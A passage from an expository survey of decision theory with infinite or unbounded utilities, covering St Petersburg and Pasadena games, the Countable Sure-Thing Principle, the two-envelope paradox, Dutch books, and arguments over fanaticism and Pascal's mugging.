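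| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | and so on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over the sure world if the gamble succeeds | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | ... |
| Loss from the sure world if it fails | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | ... |

Neither row has a finite total, but the gamble is better because each person's possible gain is at least twice her possible loss and the two are equally likely. Bounds on the relative sizes of the gains and losses are enough to apply Wilkinson's rule.

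### Cancelling a shared branch

Some choices don't depend on x. Suppose option C is the same as B, except that it pays 70 where B pays 60. If both lead to x in the same states, C is better by 9, as when both led to the same Pasadena game. Savage's sure-thing principle implies that C is better even if there is no fact about what x is worth, because it requires only that both options lead to the same outcome in those states.

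The unknown value x cancels completely only if the options have the same chance of reaching it. Suppose C leads to x with probability 0.11 and pays 70 otherwise. C is then worth 62.3 + 0.11x, and B is worth 54 + 0.1x. The difference is 8.3 + 0.01x, so C is better only if x is above −830. If the two probabilities differ by one in a billion, x has to be above about −9 billion, and an x with no lower limit might be below that. This severely restricts the method, since two real options seldom have exactly the same chance of leading to any outcome.

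The choice is less clear when two options have the same chance of leading to x but do so in different states. Suppose one of ten tickets is drawn at random. B leads to x on ticket 1 and yields 60 on the rest, while C leads to x on ticket 2 and yields 70 on the rest. Folding back with any single finite value for x makes C better by 9. The Stanford Encyclopedia contrasts this approach, which Hare calls prospectism, with his deferentialism, which permits an option if it comes out best when each state is judged on the assumptions most favourable to that option. The assumptions most favourable to B are that x is wonderful on ticket 1, where B leads to it, and terrible on ticket 2, where C does. Deferentialism therefore permits B.

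That makes no sense if x has a single unknown value, since x can't be both wonderful and terrible. It is easier to defend if there is no fact about x's value. Even then, it permits a person to give up 10 on eight of the ten tickets without improving their chance of anything.

### Decision rules when x has no limits

Several rules are meant for people who can't settle on one value or one probability. Maximin chooses the option with the best worst case, and maximax the option with the best best case. The Hurwicz criterion takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases, with weights that reflect how pessimistic the decision-maker is. The other rules in the table work with a set of values:

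- E-admissibility permits an option if it has the highest expected utility on at least one value in the set.
- Maximality permits an option unless some particular rival is better on every value.
- Interval dominance permits an option unless its highest possible expected utility is below the lowest possible expected utility of some rival.

Suppose x could be any finite number. The last column compares B with the version of C that leads to x in the same states.

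| Rule | A or B | B or C |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | A | No preference |
| Maximax | B | No preference |
| Hurwicz criterion | No answer | No answer |
| E-admissibility | Either | C |
| Maximality | Either | C |
| Interval dominance | Either | Either |

Rules that depend on an option's best or worst possible value don't work well here, because the range of values has no ends. Maximin chooses A even if A is a sure loss of a million and the chance of x is one in a trillion, because B could be worse. It also ranks B and C equally, since both have an unlimited downside. The Hurwicz criterion has to average minus infinity with plus infinity, which is undefined. A related rule averages the worst case with the decision-maker's best estimate, but unless she trusts the estimate completely, the average is still minus infinity.

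Interval dominance does no better, because it compares B on one value of x with C on another. E-admissibility and maximality use the same value for both options, so they preserve the cancellation. They differ from each other when there are more than two options. Suppose D is like B but leads to −x instead of x. For any finite x, either B or D is worth at least 54. E-admissibility therefore rules out A, which is worth only 50. Maximality permits A, because B is worse than A if x is below −40 and D is worse than A if x is above 40.

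E-admissibility seems right to exclude A here, because a fair coin toss between B and D is worth exactly 54 for every finite x, which is better than A even by maximin. But few outcomes have an exact opposite among the available options. Without such a hedge, E-admissibility and maximality both permit either A or B.

Levi adds further steps to E-admissibility, the last of which is to choose the option with the best worst case. That step picks A over B, but for the same bad reason as maximin.

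### Whether a theory should have an answer

These rules leave many options unranked, and decision theorists disagree about whether that is a fault. The dispute began with the Pasadena game. Colyvan holds that the question of whether to play it is "ill-posed", which *Perplexing expectations* denies. If Colyvan is right, a theory is not at fault for leaving that question unanswered. He doesn't excuse every gap in this way, since he uses dominance to fill some of them in *No expectations*.

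Hájek and Nover think a theory that gives no answer is defective. They welcome even more decision rules than Colyvan does, and hope future work will unify these rules.

Colyvan's position is most plausible when there is no fact about the outcome's value. The world of good and bad lives, for example, has no correct total, so no axiom could determine it. If the outcome has a value x that is merely unknown, whether to choose B is a proper question whose answer depends on x, and the decision-maker lacks information, or probabilities with a usable average.

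Even if the question is ill-posed, she still has to choose, because declining B means taking A. The natural reading of "no answer" is that she may take either, but over a series of choices this can leave her worse off. If B is neither better nor worse than 50 or 51, she may swap a sure 51 for B and then B for a sure 50, ending with 1 less than she started with. To avoid this, she has to consider the choices together, either by remembering where she started or by comparing whole plans in advance, since keeping the 51 is better than any plan that ends with 50.

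Wilkinson defends a gap in his own theory. Suppose one option is a sure world in which every second person has 1 and the rest have 0, and the other is a gamble that gives either everyone 2 or everyone 0. If the gamble's two outcomes are equally likely, his rule ranks the gamble higher. If the chance of everyone getting 2 falls to 49 per cent, the rule no longer ranks the two options. The gamble then gives each person 0.98 on average, which is less than half of the people have in the sure world and more than the other half have. Wilkinson replies that the right answer isn't obvious in this case, so a minimal theory shouldn't give one.

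This is hard to accept, since the people who gain each gain 49 times as much as each of the others loses. The difficulty is that there are infinitely many people on each side and no order in which to match them. Wilkinson points out that his rule can be combined with stronger ways of ranking worlds, some of which favour the gamble if the people have suitable positions in space and time. But then the answer depends on where people are as well as how well their lives go.

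## Whether the ranking must survive new information

Some choices in a decision tree come after the decision-maker has learnt something. If she knows she will prefer one option to another whatever she learns, it seems she should prefer that option now. A person who values the St Petersburg game above every finite amount can't always do this, and decision theorists disagree about whether that makes her irrational.

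### Swapping one ticket for another

Russell and Isaacs imagine Lin, who values money linearly and holds a ticket, A, for a St Petersburg game. A stranger offers her 100 and a ticket, B, for the same game played with a different coin, in exchange for A. The journey to make the swap would cost her 50. B has the same chances of the same prizes as A, so she would rather have B and a net gain of 50 than keep A.

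When she reaches the stranger's door, she learns that B's coin first landed heads on the fourth toss, so B pays 16. Swapping would now bring her 116, but she values A above every finite amount, so she keeps A and is 50 poorer.

```
First choice
├── stay at home: A
└── pay 50 to travel: learn what B pays
    ├── keep: A − 50
    └── swap: B + 50
```

The same would have happened after any other result, because every prize is finite. In every state, Lin ends up 50 worse off than if she had stayed at home, so she has followed a dominated plan. She can't reply that every plan was dominated, because no plan dominates staying at home.

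The story works even if the tickets aren't equally good. If B plus 50 isn't better than A, then A plus 50 is better than B, provided Lin can rank them at all. The same thing then happens with the tickets swapped.

If Lin folds back this tree, she avoids the loss. She sees that she would keep A after every result, values the journey at A − 50, and stays at home. But Russell and Isaacs have a second tree in which she still loses money. This time the stranger will visit Lin unless she pays 50 to prevent it. If he comes, he will tell her what her ticket pays, and then offer her B in exchange for A and 100.

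```
First choice
├── pay 50 to prevent the visit: A − 50
└── allow the visit: learn what A pays
    ├── keep: A
    └── swap: B − 100
```

Lin can predict that she would swap, since B − 100 is still worth more to her than any finite prize. But at present she thinks B − 100 is worse than A − 50, so she pays to prevent the visit. If she had allowed the visit and kept her ticket, she would have been 50 better off in every state. This result is more troubling for decision trees than the first, because folding back causes the loss.

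### The Countable Sure-Thing Principle

Russell and Isaacs trace both losses to a gap between what Lin prefers now and what she will prefer once she knows more. The Countable Sure-Thing Principle forbids this gap. It concerns any question with countably many possible answers, each of which has a positive probability:

- If one option is at least as good as another given every answer, it is at least as good overall.
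- If it is also better given some answer, it is better overall.

For questions with finitely many answers, this is equivalent to Savage's sure-thing principle, given completeness and the assumption that only the outcomes still possible matter once the answer is known.

Lin's two tickets are a counterexample to the countable version. Whatever A pays, B is better than that finite amount, so the principle implies that B is better than A. But whatever B pays, A is better than that amount, so the principle also implies that A is better than B, which is a contradiction.

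Chalmers (2002), in *The St. Petersburg Two-Envelope Paradox*, explains the conflict using the expected gain from swapping. In the table below, each entry is the gain from swapping A for B multiplied by its probability. For example, the chance that A pays 2 and B pays 8 is 1/16, and the gain is 6, so the entry is 6/16, or 3/8.

| | B pays 2 | B pays 4 | B pays 8 | B pays 16 | ... | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
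| A pays 2 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 7/16 | ... | +∞ |
| A pays 4 | −1/4 | 0 | 1/8 | 3/16 | ... | +∞ |
| A pays 8 | −3/8 | −1/8 | 0 | 1/16 | ... | +∞ |
| A pays 16 | −7/16 | −3/16 | −1/16 | 0 | ... | +∞ |
| ... | ... | ... | ... | ... | ... | |
| Total | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ | | |

If you learn what A pays, only one row of the table remains, and swapping is better in every row. Learning what B pays leaves one column instead, and keeping A is better in every column. The whole table has no total, because its positive entries add up to infinity and its negative entries to minus infinity.

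### The two-envelope paradox

Chalmers used this case, with envelopes instead of tickets, to diagnose an older puzzle. One envelope contains twice as much money as another, and a person receives one of them at random. If hers contains x, the other seems equally likely to contain 2x or x/2, which averages 1.25x. This is more than x for any amount x, so it seems she should swap without looking. But the same reasoning would apply if she held the other envelope.

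Part of the mistake is to treat 2x and x/2 as equally likely for every x, which no probability distribution allows. Correcting this doesn't always remove the puzzle. *The two-envelope paradox* (Broome 1995) describes distributions that still generate it, and connects them to the St Petersburg game. For example, let the smaller amount be 2ⁿ with probability 2ⁿ/3ⁿ⁺¹, starting from n = 0. The pair of 2 and 4 then has probability 2/9, and the pair of 4 and 8 has probability 4/27. A person who finds 4 in her envelope should think that the other contains 2 with probability 3/5 and 8 with probability 2/5. The average is 4.4, so she gains 10 per cent on average by swapping. If she finds 1, the other envelope must contain 2, and if she finds any other amount, the average gain is again 10 per cent.

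This can happen only when the amounts have an infinite expected value. Chalmers concludes that the error in such cases is to infer "better" from "better whatever x is". He restricts dominance reasoning rather than rejecting it, and leaves open how weak the restriction could be. *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox* (Ackermans 2025) sorts the fallacies into three kinds: formal mistakes such as equivocation, neglect of uncertainty about a unit of measurement, and invalid decision rules. Chalmers's diagnosis of the infinite case is of the third kind.

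Russell and Isaacs suspect instead that if the principle has strong independent support, the envelope case is evidence against the preferences that violate it.

### How little the contradiction needs

Goodsell shows that refusing to compare two St Petersburg games is not enough to save the principle, and neither is denying that equal chances of the same prizes make them equally good. For the games X and Y from the discussion of additive differences, Y pays 2 if an extra coin lands heads and 2X if it lands tails. If X pays 2ⁿ, Y has an even chance of paying 2 or 2ⁿ⁺¹, which averages 2ⁿ + 1. So Y is better than X given every result of X, and by the countable principle it is better overall.

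Let W be a third St Petersburg game, played with its own coins, and let n be the number of tosses in the longer of X and W. Given n, neither game can pay more than 2ⁿ, and both have the same chance of each prize up to that amount. X and W are therefore equally good given every value of n, and so equally good overall. The same argument makes W and Y equally good. But then X and Y are equally good too, which contradicts the first result. At this second stage, Goodsell needs stochastic equivalence and completeness only for gambles with finitely many outcomes, where few people object to them.

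A still simpler argument doesn't use completeness or transitivity at all. It needs three premises:

1. No gamble is better than itself.
2. There is an endless list of prizes, each more than twice as good as the one before, compared with getting nothing.
3. If every part of a mixture is replaced with something better, the whole mixture becomes better, even when it has infinitely many parts.

Suppose a gamble pays 0 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, 9 with probability 1/16, and so on. We can replace each payoff with a fair coin toss between 0 and the next payoff up, so the 0 becomes an even chance of 0 or 1, the 1 becomes an even chance of 0 or 3, and so on. Each replacement is an improvement. But the new gamble has the same payoffs with the same probabilities as the original, so the third premise implies that the gamble is better than itself.

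If there are unlimited losses as well as gains, a weaker third premise is enough, one that only compares gambles with a sure outcome. Suppose that a mixture is better than nothing if all its parts are better than nothing, and worse than nothing if all its parts are worse. Let a gamble pay 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Multiplied by their probabilities, the payoffs are:

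0.5, −0.75, 1.125, −1.6875, ...

If we pair the first outcome with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, every pair has a negative total, so the gamble is worse than nothing. But if we leave the first outcome by itself and pair the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on, every part has a positive total, so the gamble is better than nothing.

A gamble that pays 1, −2, 4, −8 and so on with the same probabilities raises the problem for indifference. Goodsell's symmetry axioms imply that this gamble is worth 1/4, because it is the alternating St Petersburg game, worth −1/2, with every payoff multiplied by −1/2. But its results fall into pairs that are each worth exactly 0. If a person will be indifferent between the gamble and nothing once she learns which pair contains the result, whichever pair it is, it seems that she should be indifferent already.

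### One stage or two

Weak expectations lead to a similar conflict in the Pasadena game, where the weak expectation is about 0.69. Suppose the player first learns which of several groups contains the result, and later learns the result itself. The groups below follow the order of terms that raised the game's total to 1.04.

| First heads on toss | Probability of the group | Contribution to the sum | Expected payoff given the group |
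|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 or 2 | 0.8750 | 0.8333 | 0.95 |
| 5, 7 or 4 | 0.1016 | 0.0929 | 0.91 |
| 9, 11 or 6 | 0.0181 | 0.0354 | 1.96 |
| 13, 15 or 8 | 0.0041 | 0.0186 | 4.58 |

Every group is a finite gamble worth more than 0.9, and the values keep rising after the fourth group. A person who goes by weak expectations would sell the game for 0.9 before the first stage but refuse that price after it, whichever group came up.

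One response is to value a two-stage gamble differently from a one-stage gamble with the same payoffs and probabilities. That requires giving up stochastic equivalence, which Goodsell says Lauwers and Vallentyne do in *A Tree Can Make a Difference* (2017). This response may help someone choosing between two separate games, but it doesn't help someone who owns a single Pasadena ticket and hears the result in two instalments, because she has the same ticket throughout.

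### Why the arguments for Savage's principle seem to carry over

Russell and Isaacs argue that the usual reasons for accepting Savage's finite principle support the countable one almost as well. Someone who violates the finite principle will, in some trees, follow a dominated plan because of what she learns, as a person who cuts off the tails did when a coin toss put a million at risk. Lin makes the same mistake about a question with infinitely many answers. Such questions are ordinary, since nobody about to look out of a window has a finite list of everything she might see.

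Another reason comes from Good's 1966 theorem on the value of information, which shows that a person who maximises expected utility never prefers to choose with less information, as long as the information is free and she will know exactly what she has learnt. Yet before she leaves home, Lin would rather commit to the swap than let B's result guide her.

Arntzenius adds a case in which a friend who shares your beliefs and values then learns something he isn't allowed to tell you. He can only advise you what to do, and surely you should take his advice. If Lin's friend knew what B paid, he would advise her to keep A, whatever the amount was. She can work out his advice without asking him, yet she still prefers to swap.

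Some arguments for the finite principle don't extend so easily to the countable one. Russell and Isaacs mention arguments about long-run results and about sets of bets made at a single time. They also think suspicion of the countable principle is reasonable, since it rules out preferences that seem harmless, such as Methuselah's willingness to give up a dollar for any chance, however small, of enough extra years. But given such a preference, someone can construct a gamble that is sure to give Methuselah a finite lifespan and for which he would trade any finite lifespan. He then runs into the same trouble as Lin.

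### Whether Lin has made a mistake

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) argue in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* that Dutch books, sets of bets that together guarantee a loss, prove nothing in infinite cases. They take this as evidence that reasonable people may have unbounded utilities. One of their arguments, about a game with two rounds, applies to Lin. A person who can't control her future self may reason faultlessly in each round and still lose overall. On this view she is rational but unlucky to be in a situation where rational people lose.

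Russell and Isaacs reply that this excuse does not depend on infinity. If it excuses Lin, it also excuses everyone who loses money by violating the finite principle, and then a major argument for standard decision theory fails too.

Some philosophers, including Brian Hedden, accept that consequence. They hold that rationality governs what a person does at a single time, not how her choices fit together. Lin before the journey and Lin at the stranger's door are then like two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, who can each act rationally and do badly together. This position is coherent, but it handles the lost 50 better than the friend's advice. Lin can foresee that advice while she is still at home, so her views at that time are already in tension.

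She could also commit to the swap before setting out and go through with it whatever her phone shows. Russell and Isaacs regard this as giving up, because decision theory would then guide only the choice of a plan. If B pays 2, the plan requires her to hand over A for 102. Most people would gladly do so, since A pays more than 102 only one time in 64. But the payoffs represent utility, so they already reflect how much Lin cares about the larger prizes. She can't consider the trade a good one at the door without giving up the values that make a St Petersburg ticket worth so much to her.

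Goodsell keeps Savage's finite principle and rejects the countable one, a combination he proved consistent with unbounded utility. Lin would still lose her 50, because his theory ranks A and B equally, so she still prefers B plus 50 when she sets out. He doesn't claim to have settled whether unbounded utility or the countable principle is false. He finds the principle very tempting but thinks its failure may be just one more surprise about infinity.

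A small change to the story gives his view some support. Suppose Lin's phone reports only the first thousand tosses and otherwise displays "later". She plans to keep A if she sees a number and to swap if she sees "later", since B would then be a St Petersburg game with every prize multiplied by 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Goodsell's truncation rule makes this plan better than staying at home by more than any finite amount, because she keeps A in almost every case and also gets the rare large prizes that give B its infinite expectation. The same is true if the phone reports a million tosses. The journey becomes a sure loss only if the phone can report every possible result.

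So Lin has no trouble with any question that has finitely many answers. This makes it more plausible that her loss is peculiar to infinite questions, and not a sign that her preferences are confused in general. But the second tree still counts against her, since she pays 50 to avoid hearing a single finite number.

### Trees with infinitely many choices

Lin makes at most two choices, and she has a plan that no other plan dominates. Some well-known puzzles about infinity have neither feature. The philosopher Vann McGee's "airtight Dutch book" of 1999, which *Trust in Bayes* discusses, is meant to show that anyone whose utility is unbounded is open to a Dutch book. The following bets show how an infinite series can guarantee a loss. They depend on when a fair coin first lands heads, and the tossing starts only after the betting ends.

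| | Toss 1 | Toss 2 | Toss 3 | Toss 4 | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | −1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Bet 2 | 0 | −4 | 9 | 0 | 1/8 |
| Bet 3 | 0 | 0 | −10 | 21 | 1/16 |
| Bet 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −22 | 1/32 |
| All the bets | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | |

(Bet 4 also pays 45 if the first heads comes on toss 5, and the later bets follow the same pattern.)

Each bet is favourable, and so is any finite number of them together. The first three have a combined expected gain of 7/16, and adding more brings the total closer to 1/2. But a person who accepts all of them loses 1 however the coin lands. There is no best place to stop, because accepting the first n + 1 bets is always better than accepting only the first n.

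Bounding utility would block this series, whose stakes must grow without limit, but it doesn't block every puzzle of this kind. In Arntzenius and colleagues' case of Satan's apple, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to Eve. She can take any finite number without penalty, but if she takes infinitely many, God expels her from the Garden. Suppose the nth slice has a utility of 1/2ⁿ and expulsion has a utility of −1,000. Utility is then bounded. Eve is better off taking each slice, whatever she does about the others, but taking them all leaves her far worse off than taking none.

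Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, use the term "discontinuity at infinity" for cases where a series of choices, each of which seems reasonable, leads towards a final result much worse than the results along the way would suggest. They examine whether Eve could solve the problem by binding herself to a limit or by deliberating in a suitable way. They conclude that if such solutions fail, money-pump arguments are invalid, because people with no obvious fault in their preferences are open to money pumps.

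Arntzenius and colleagues defend people like Eve by claiming that a decision rule isn't at fault if it leads to disaster only for people who can't bind themselves. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, shows that this claim has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and suggests rejecting it.

When there is always a better plan, it seems unfair to blame someone for choosing a plan that another one beats. Russell and Isaacs accept this and limit their argument to people who choose a dominated plan when an undominated one is available. Eve's case therefore doesn't excuse Lin. It could still weaken the arguments against Lin if it shows that money pumps are never evidence of irrationality, but the arguments about information and advice don't rely on money pumps.

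### Which remedies pass

Bounded utility satisfies the Countable Sure-Thing Principle because every option has a finite expected utility, which equals the average of its expected utilities given each answer, weighted by the answers' probabilities. Lexical orderings also satisfy it if every place in the list has a bounded scale, because the same averaging works at each place. By Russell's theorem about lexical utilities, these are the only complete and transitive preferences that satisfy the principle and depend only on the probabilities of outcomes.

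Ord's hyperreal values fail because they put a St Petersburg ticket above every finite amount and give both of Lin's tickets the same value, so Lin would make the same wasted journey if she followed them. Chen and Rubio's surreal theory avoids the problem only because it doesn't cover trees with infinitely many states.

Ignoring very small probabilities solves Lin's problem with the ticket swap. With Buffon's threshold, her ticket is worth about 13, so she accepts 116 for it. But ignoring them also violates Savage's principle itself, as in the coin toss that risked a million, so this remedy fails even for questions with finitely many answers.

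Colyvan's relative expectations handle new information better than the other rules that allow unbounded utility. If the difference between two options has a finite average, that average can't be positive overall and negative given every possible result. His rule therefore never reverses a ranking the way weak expectations do in the two-stage Pasadena game. It avoids a reversal in Lin's case by not ranking her tickets before she knows a result, although the countable principle would require a ranking. This gives her no reason either to travel or to stay at home, so she could still set out, learn what B pays, and come back 50 poorer.

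## How much a very small probability may count

Lin's troubles come from a ticket with infinitely many possible prizes. Decision theorists also disagree about whether a large enough prize can always make up for a tiny chance of winning it, in much simpler gambles that offer one prize or nothing.

### The devil's trades

Beckstead and Thomas imagine a person on her deathbed. God gives her a ticket for one more year of happy life, and the devil offers to swap it for a ticket for 10 years that works with probability 0.999. Next he offers 100 years with probability 0.999². Each further trade multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999.

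| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 0.905 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.368 |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Every trade looks like a bargain, but a person who accepts 50,000 of them has swapped a certain year for almost certain death that night. She has three ways to respond:

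- She can accept every trade and conclude that the last ticket is better than the first. The devil can bring the probability down to any positive level in finitely many steps (one in a million takes about 13,800), so this leads to fanaticism, the view that any probability, however small, of a good enough outcome beats a certain modest good. Beckstead and Thomas call it recklessness.
- She can refuse a trade, even if the devil offers to multiply the years by far more than 10. A slight loss of probability then outweighs any gain, however large. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity.
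- She can say that each ticket is better than the one before, but deny that the last is better than the first. This gives up transitivity. If she also prefers the first ticket to the last, she would pay a small fee for every trade, including one from the last ticket back to the first, and end up poorer with the ticket she started with.

The chain shows that every theory gives some advice that is hard to accept, but none of these positions contradicts itself.

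### How far each theory goes

The main theories differ widely on when to stop accepting smaller probabilities of larger payoffs. In the table below, the row with a limit on utility uses the curve v/(1 + v/L) from the discussion of bounded utility, where v is the number of years and L is 10¹⁵. In the other rows, utility is proportional to years.

| Theory | Response to the devil |
|---|---|
| Expected utility without a limit | Accepts every trade |
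| Expected utility with squared probabilities | Accepts every trade |
| Expected utility with a limit | Accepts 18 trades and refuses the 19th |
| Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 | Accepts 9,205 trades and refuses the next |
| Stochastic dominance alone | Doesn't rank any ticket against the next |

Squaring the probabilities, as one version of Buchak's theory does, makes hardly any difference, because each trade still multiplies the ticket's value by 9.98. If utility has a limit, the person stops while she still has a 98 per cent chance of 10¹⁸ years. Under Buffon's threshold, she goes almost as far as the fanatic, trading until her chance is about one in 10,000, and then stops abruptly. Beckstead and Thomas point out that, under a threshold, creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below it is no better than creating a single life with a probability just above it.

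Stochastic dominance counts as timid on their definition because it never ranks the next ticket as better. But it doesn't rank that ticket as worse either, so it permits her to accept all the trades.

Someone with a lexical ordering can be timid about finite goods and still let a tiny chance of an infinite good outweigh any of them. If the component for finite goods is bounded, as Russell's theorem about lexical utilities requires, she refuses one of the devil's trades, but she would still give up any finite number of years for any chance of heaven. Fanatics can hardly avoid giving tiny chances of heaven this much weight, because if a one-in-a-trillion chance of enough finite years beats a sure good, the same chance of endless years should beat it too.

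### What it costs to refuse

On a timid theory, a 0.1 chance of saving 1,000 people might be no worse than a 0.099 chance of saving any number. Beckstead and Thomas argue against such a theory by changing the first gamble in small steps. Suppose a raffle has a 0.1 chance of starting a machine that saves 1,000 people. An engineer modifies the machine so that, when it starts, it saves 10,000 people 99% of the time and 999 people otherwise. This looks like a clear improvement, because it saves 9,000 more people with probability 0.099 and one fewer with probability 0.001. The next change raises the larger number to 100,000 and lowers the smaller one to 998.

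After 1,000 such changes, the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people with probability 0.099 and otherwise saves nobody. If every change is an improvement, the final gamble is better than the original, but under the timid theory it is not. A defender of the theory therefore has to say that at some step, a 0.001 chance of losing one life outweighs a 0.099 chance of saving ten times as many people, which is harder to believe than that one should refuse a single trade with the devil.

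A limit on utility also doesn't rule out every bet on a very small probability. In another of their examples, the inhabitants of a utopia have good records of an equally happy past, but can't quite exclude a conspiracy to hide past horrors. They can either benefit everyone alive or help a few people in a way that works only if the conspiracy is real. Suppose the world's utility is within 0.000001 units of the limit if the records are true. Benefiting everyone then adds at most 0.000001. If the conspiracy has a probability of one in a million, and helping the few would add 2 units in that case, the expected gain from helping them is 0.000002. A bounded theory therefore recommends the second option, although it almost certainly helps nobody.

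### Pascal's mugging

The best-known case against fanaticism comes from Nick Bostrom's 2009 paper *Pascal's Mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with an enormous reward. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying and gives the promise a probability of, say, one in a quadrillion. The mugger then promises two quadrillion extra days of happy life. If the wallet is worth one happy day and utility is proportional to days, the offer has an expected value of two happy days, so Pascal should hand over the wallet.

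This is the finite counterpart of the Wager. Pascal's God offers a reward that outweighs every finite good at any positive probability, whereas the mugger has to find out what probability Pascal assigns to his promise and promise a large enough finite reward. Banning infinite outcomes from decision theory therefore doesn't protect Pascal. A low enough limit on utility protects him, and so does ignoring probabilities below a threshold, if the threshold is above one in a quadrillion.

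Paying the mugger is absurd, but a person who pays needn't have inconsistent preferences. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, replies that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false positive was one in a hundred as when it was one in a million. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1 per cent risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. The reply has some force, but it weakens the case against timidity, which relies on our judgement about the difference between 10⁹⁰⁰⁰ and 10⁹⁰⁰¹ years.

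A fanatic may also be able to refuse the mugger. Fanaticism is a claim about prizes that grow while their probability stays fixed, but Pascal may find larger promises less credible. If he always gives a promise of N days a probability below 1/N, no promise is large enough to persuade him.

In *Saving Fanaticism*, Kowalczyk explains people's reluctance differently. Suppose a reliable expert says that a donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives. If the expert's estimate could be off by 1 in 100 quadrillion, the expected number of lives saved could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25. A rational person could then doubt that donating is better than saving one life for certain, even if fanaticism is true. The range explains the doubt but doesn't justify keeping the money, since its midpoint is 1.25 lives, which is more than one.

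### From tiny chances to St Petersburg

Beckstead and Thomas show, without assuming expected utility, that fanaticism also leads back to the St Petersburg game. For any good x₀, a fanatic can name a good x₁ such that a 1/2 chance of x₁ is better than x₀ for sure. She can then name x₂ such that a 1/4 chance of x₂ is better than x₁ for sure, and so on. A gamble with a 1/2 chance of x₁, a 1/4 chance of x₂, a 1/8 chance of x₃ and so on is then better than every prize it offers. So a person who accepts fanaticism for reasons other than expected utility still faces Lin's problem. To avoid it, she would have to deny that this gamble is at least as good as one that offers a single one of its prizes at the same chance and nothing otherwise.

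Someone who can't decide between the two views may split her confidence between them. Beckstead and Thomas argue that this doesn't help if she treats uncertainty about value in the same way as other uncertainty. Suppose she and all the theories she takes seriously rank finite gambles by expected utility. Suppose too that she prefers an option whenever one of the theories favours it and none opposes it. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, her utility function is then a weighted sum of theirs:

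u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + ... + αₙuₙ,

where every weight is positive. If one theory's utility has no upper limit, neither does the sum, however small that theory's weight. She can escape by acting only on the theory she finds most probable, but then a theory with 49 per cent of her confidence may have no influence at all.

### Lives in distant galaxies

One argument for fanaticism concerns people whom the decision-maker can't affect. Suppose that n happy lives will exist in a distant galaxy with probability p, whatever she does. Option B creates n lives here with a tiny probability q. Option C creates N lives here with probability p, in the same states of the world in which the distant lives exist. Here p is a trillion times q, and N is a trillion times n.

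| | Probability p | Probability q | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant galaxy | n | 0 | 0 |
| Added by B | 0 | n | 0 |
| Added by C | N | 0 | 0 |
| Total with B | n | n | 0 |
| Total with C | n + N | 0 | 0 |

C is plainly better if we look only at what the options add. But in the totals, C has a slightly lower chance of a much larger number of lives. For some numbers of this kind, a timid theory therefore implies that C is not better, just because of what may happen in another galaxy. A defender of timidity has to give up Separability, the principle that distant lives can't change how two options rank if those lives are the same under both.

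Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, shows that fanatics can't rely on Separability in full generality either. Russell adapts the tickets of Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane so that one creates happy lives here and the other creates them in the distant galaxy. If only the number of lives matters, Separability then contradicts stochastic dominance, much as additivity did.

A fanatic can restrict Separability to gambles with finitely many outcomes. The restricted principle is consistent with stochastic dominance and still supports the argument, but Russell finds it hard to say why distant lives should be irrelevant only when the gambles are finite. A critic of fanaticism can keep Separability in full by putting a separate limit on the value of each galaxy. Then no number of happy lives in a galaxy near its limit can make up for large losses elsewhere.

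### The Indology argument

Wilkinson's main argument also uses distant lives, but it adds a chance to learn about them. His starting example is a choice between giving 2,000 dollars to a charity that is certain to prevent one death from malaria and funding speculative research with a minute chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. The general argument needs only finite numbers. Russell restates it in a form that doesn't assume that value is a simple total:

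1. Suppose fanaticism is false. Then some long shot is no better than a modest sure thing, however large its prize.
2. Nobody knows how well life went in the ancient Indus Valley. As Tarsney proved, enough uncertainty of this sort can make the long shot, together with the unknown background, stochastically dominate the sure thing with the same background. So the long shot is better.
3. If archaeologists established exactly how well life went there, the long shot would again be no better, whatever they found. A known, unaffected past shouldn't change the ranking.

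A critic of fanaticism therefore knows what she would conclude after years of research, but has to conclude the opposite now. Wilkinson finds this much more absurd than fanaticism.

Russell replies that the argument's premises contradict one another. The argument makes anti-fanatics look irrational by assuming that if one option is no better than another, whatever the answer to some question, then it is no better overall. Together with stochastic dominance, this principle also rules out fanaticism, because it puts fanatics in Lin's position. She prefers B and 50 to A, but not once she knows what B yields.

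The principle fails even in a finite case if some goods are incomparable. Suppose a hike and a theatre show are incomparable, and adding a sticker to the hike makes it slightly better but still incomparable to the show. A fair coin is tossed. One option gives the hike and sticker on heads and the show on tails. The other gives the show on heads and the plain hike on tails. Both give an even chance of the hike or the show, but the first adds a sticker to the hike, so it is better by stochastic dominance. Yet it isn't better given either heads or tails.

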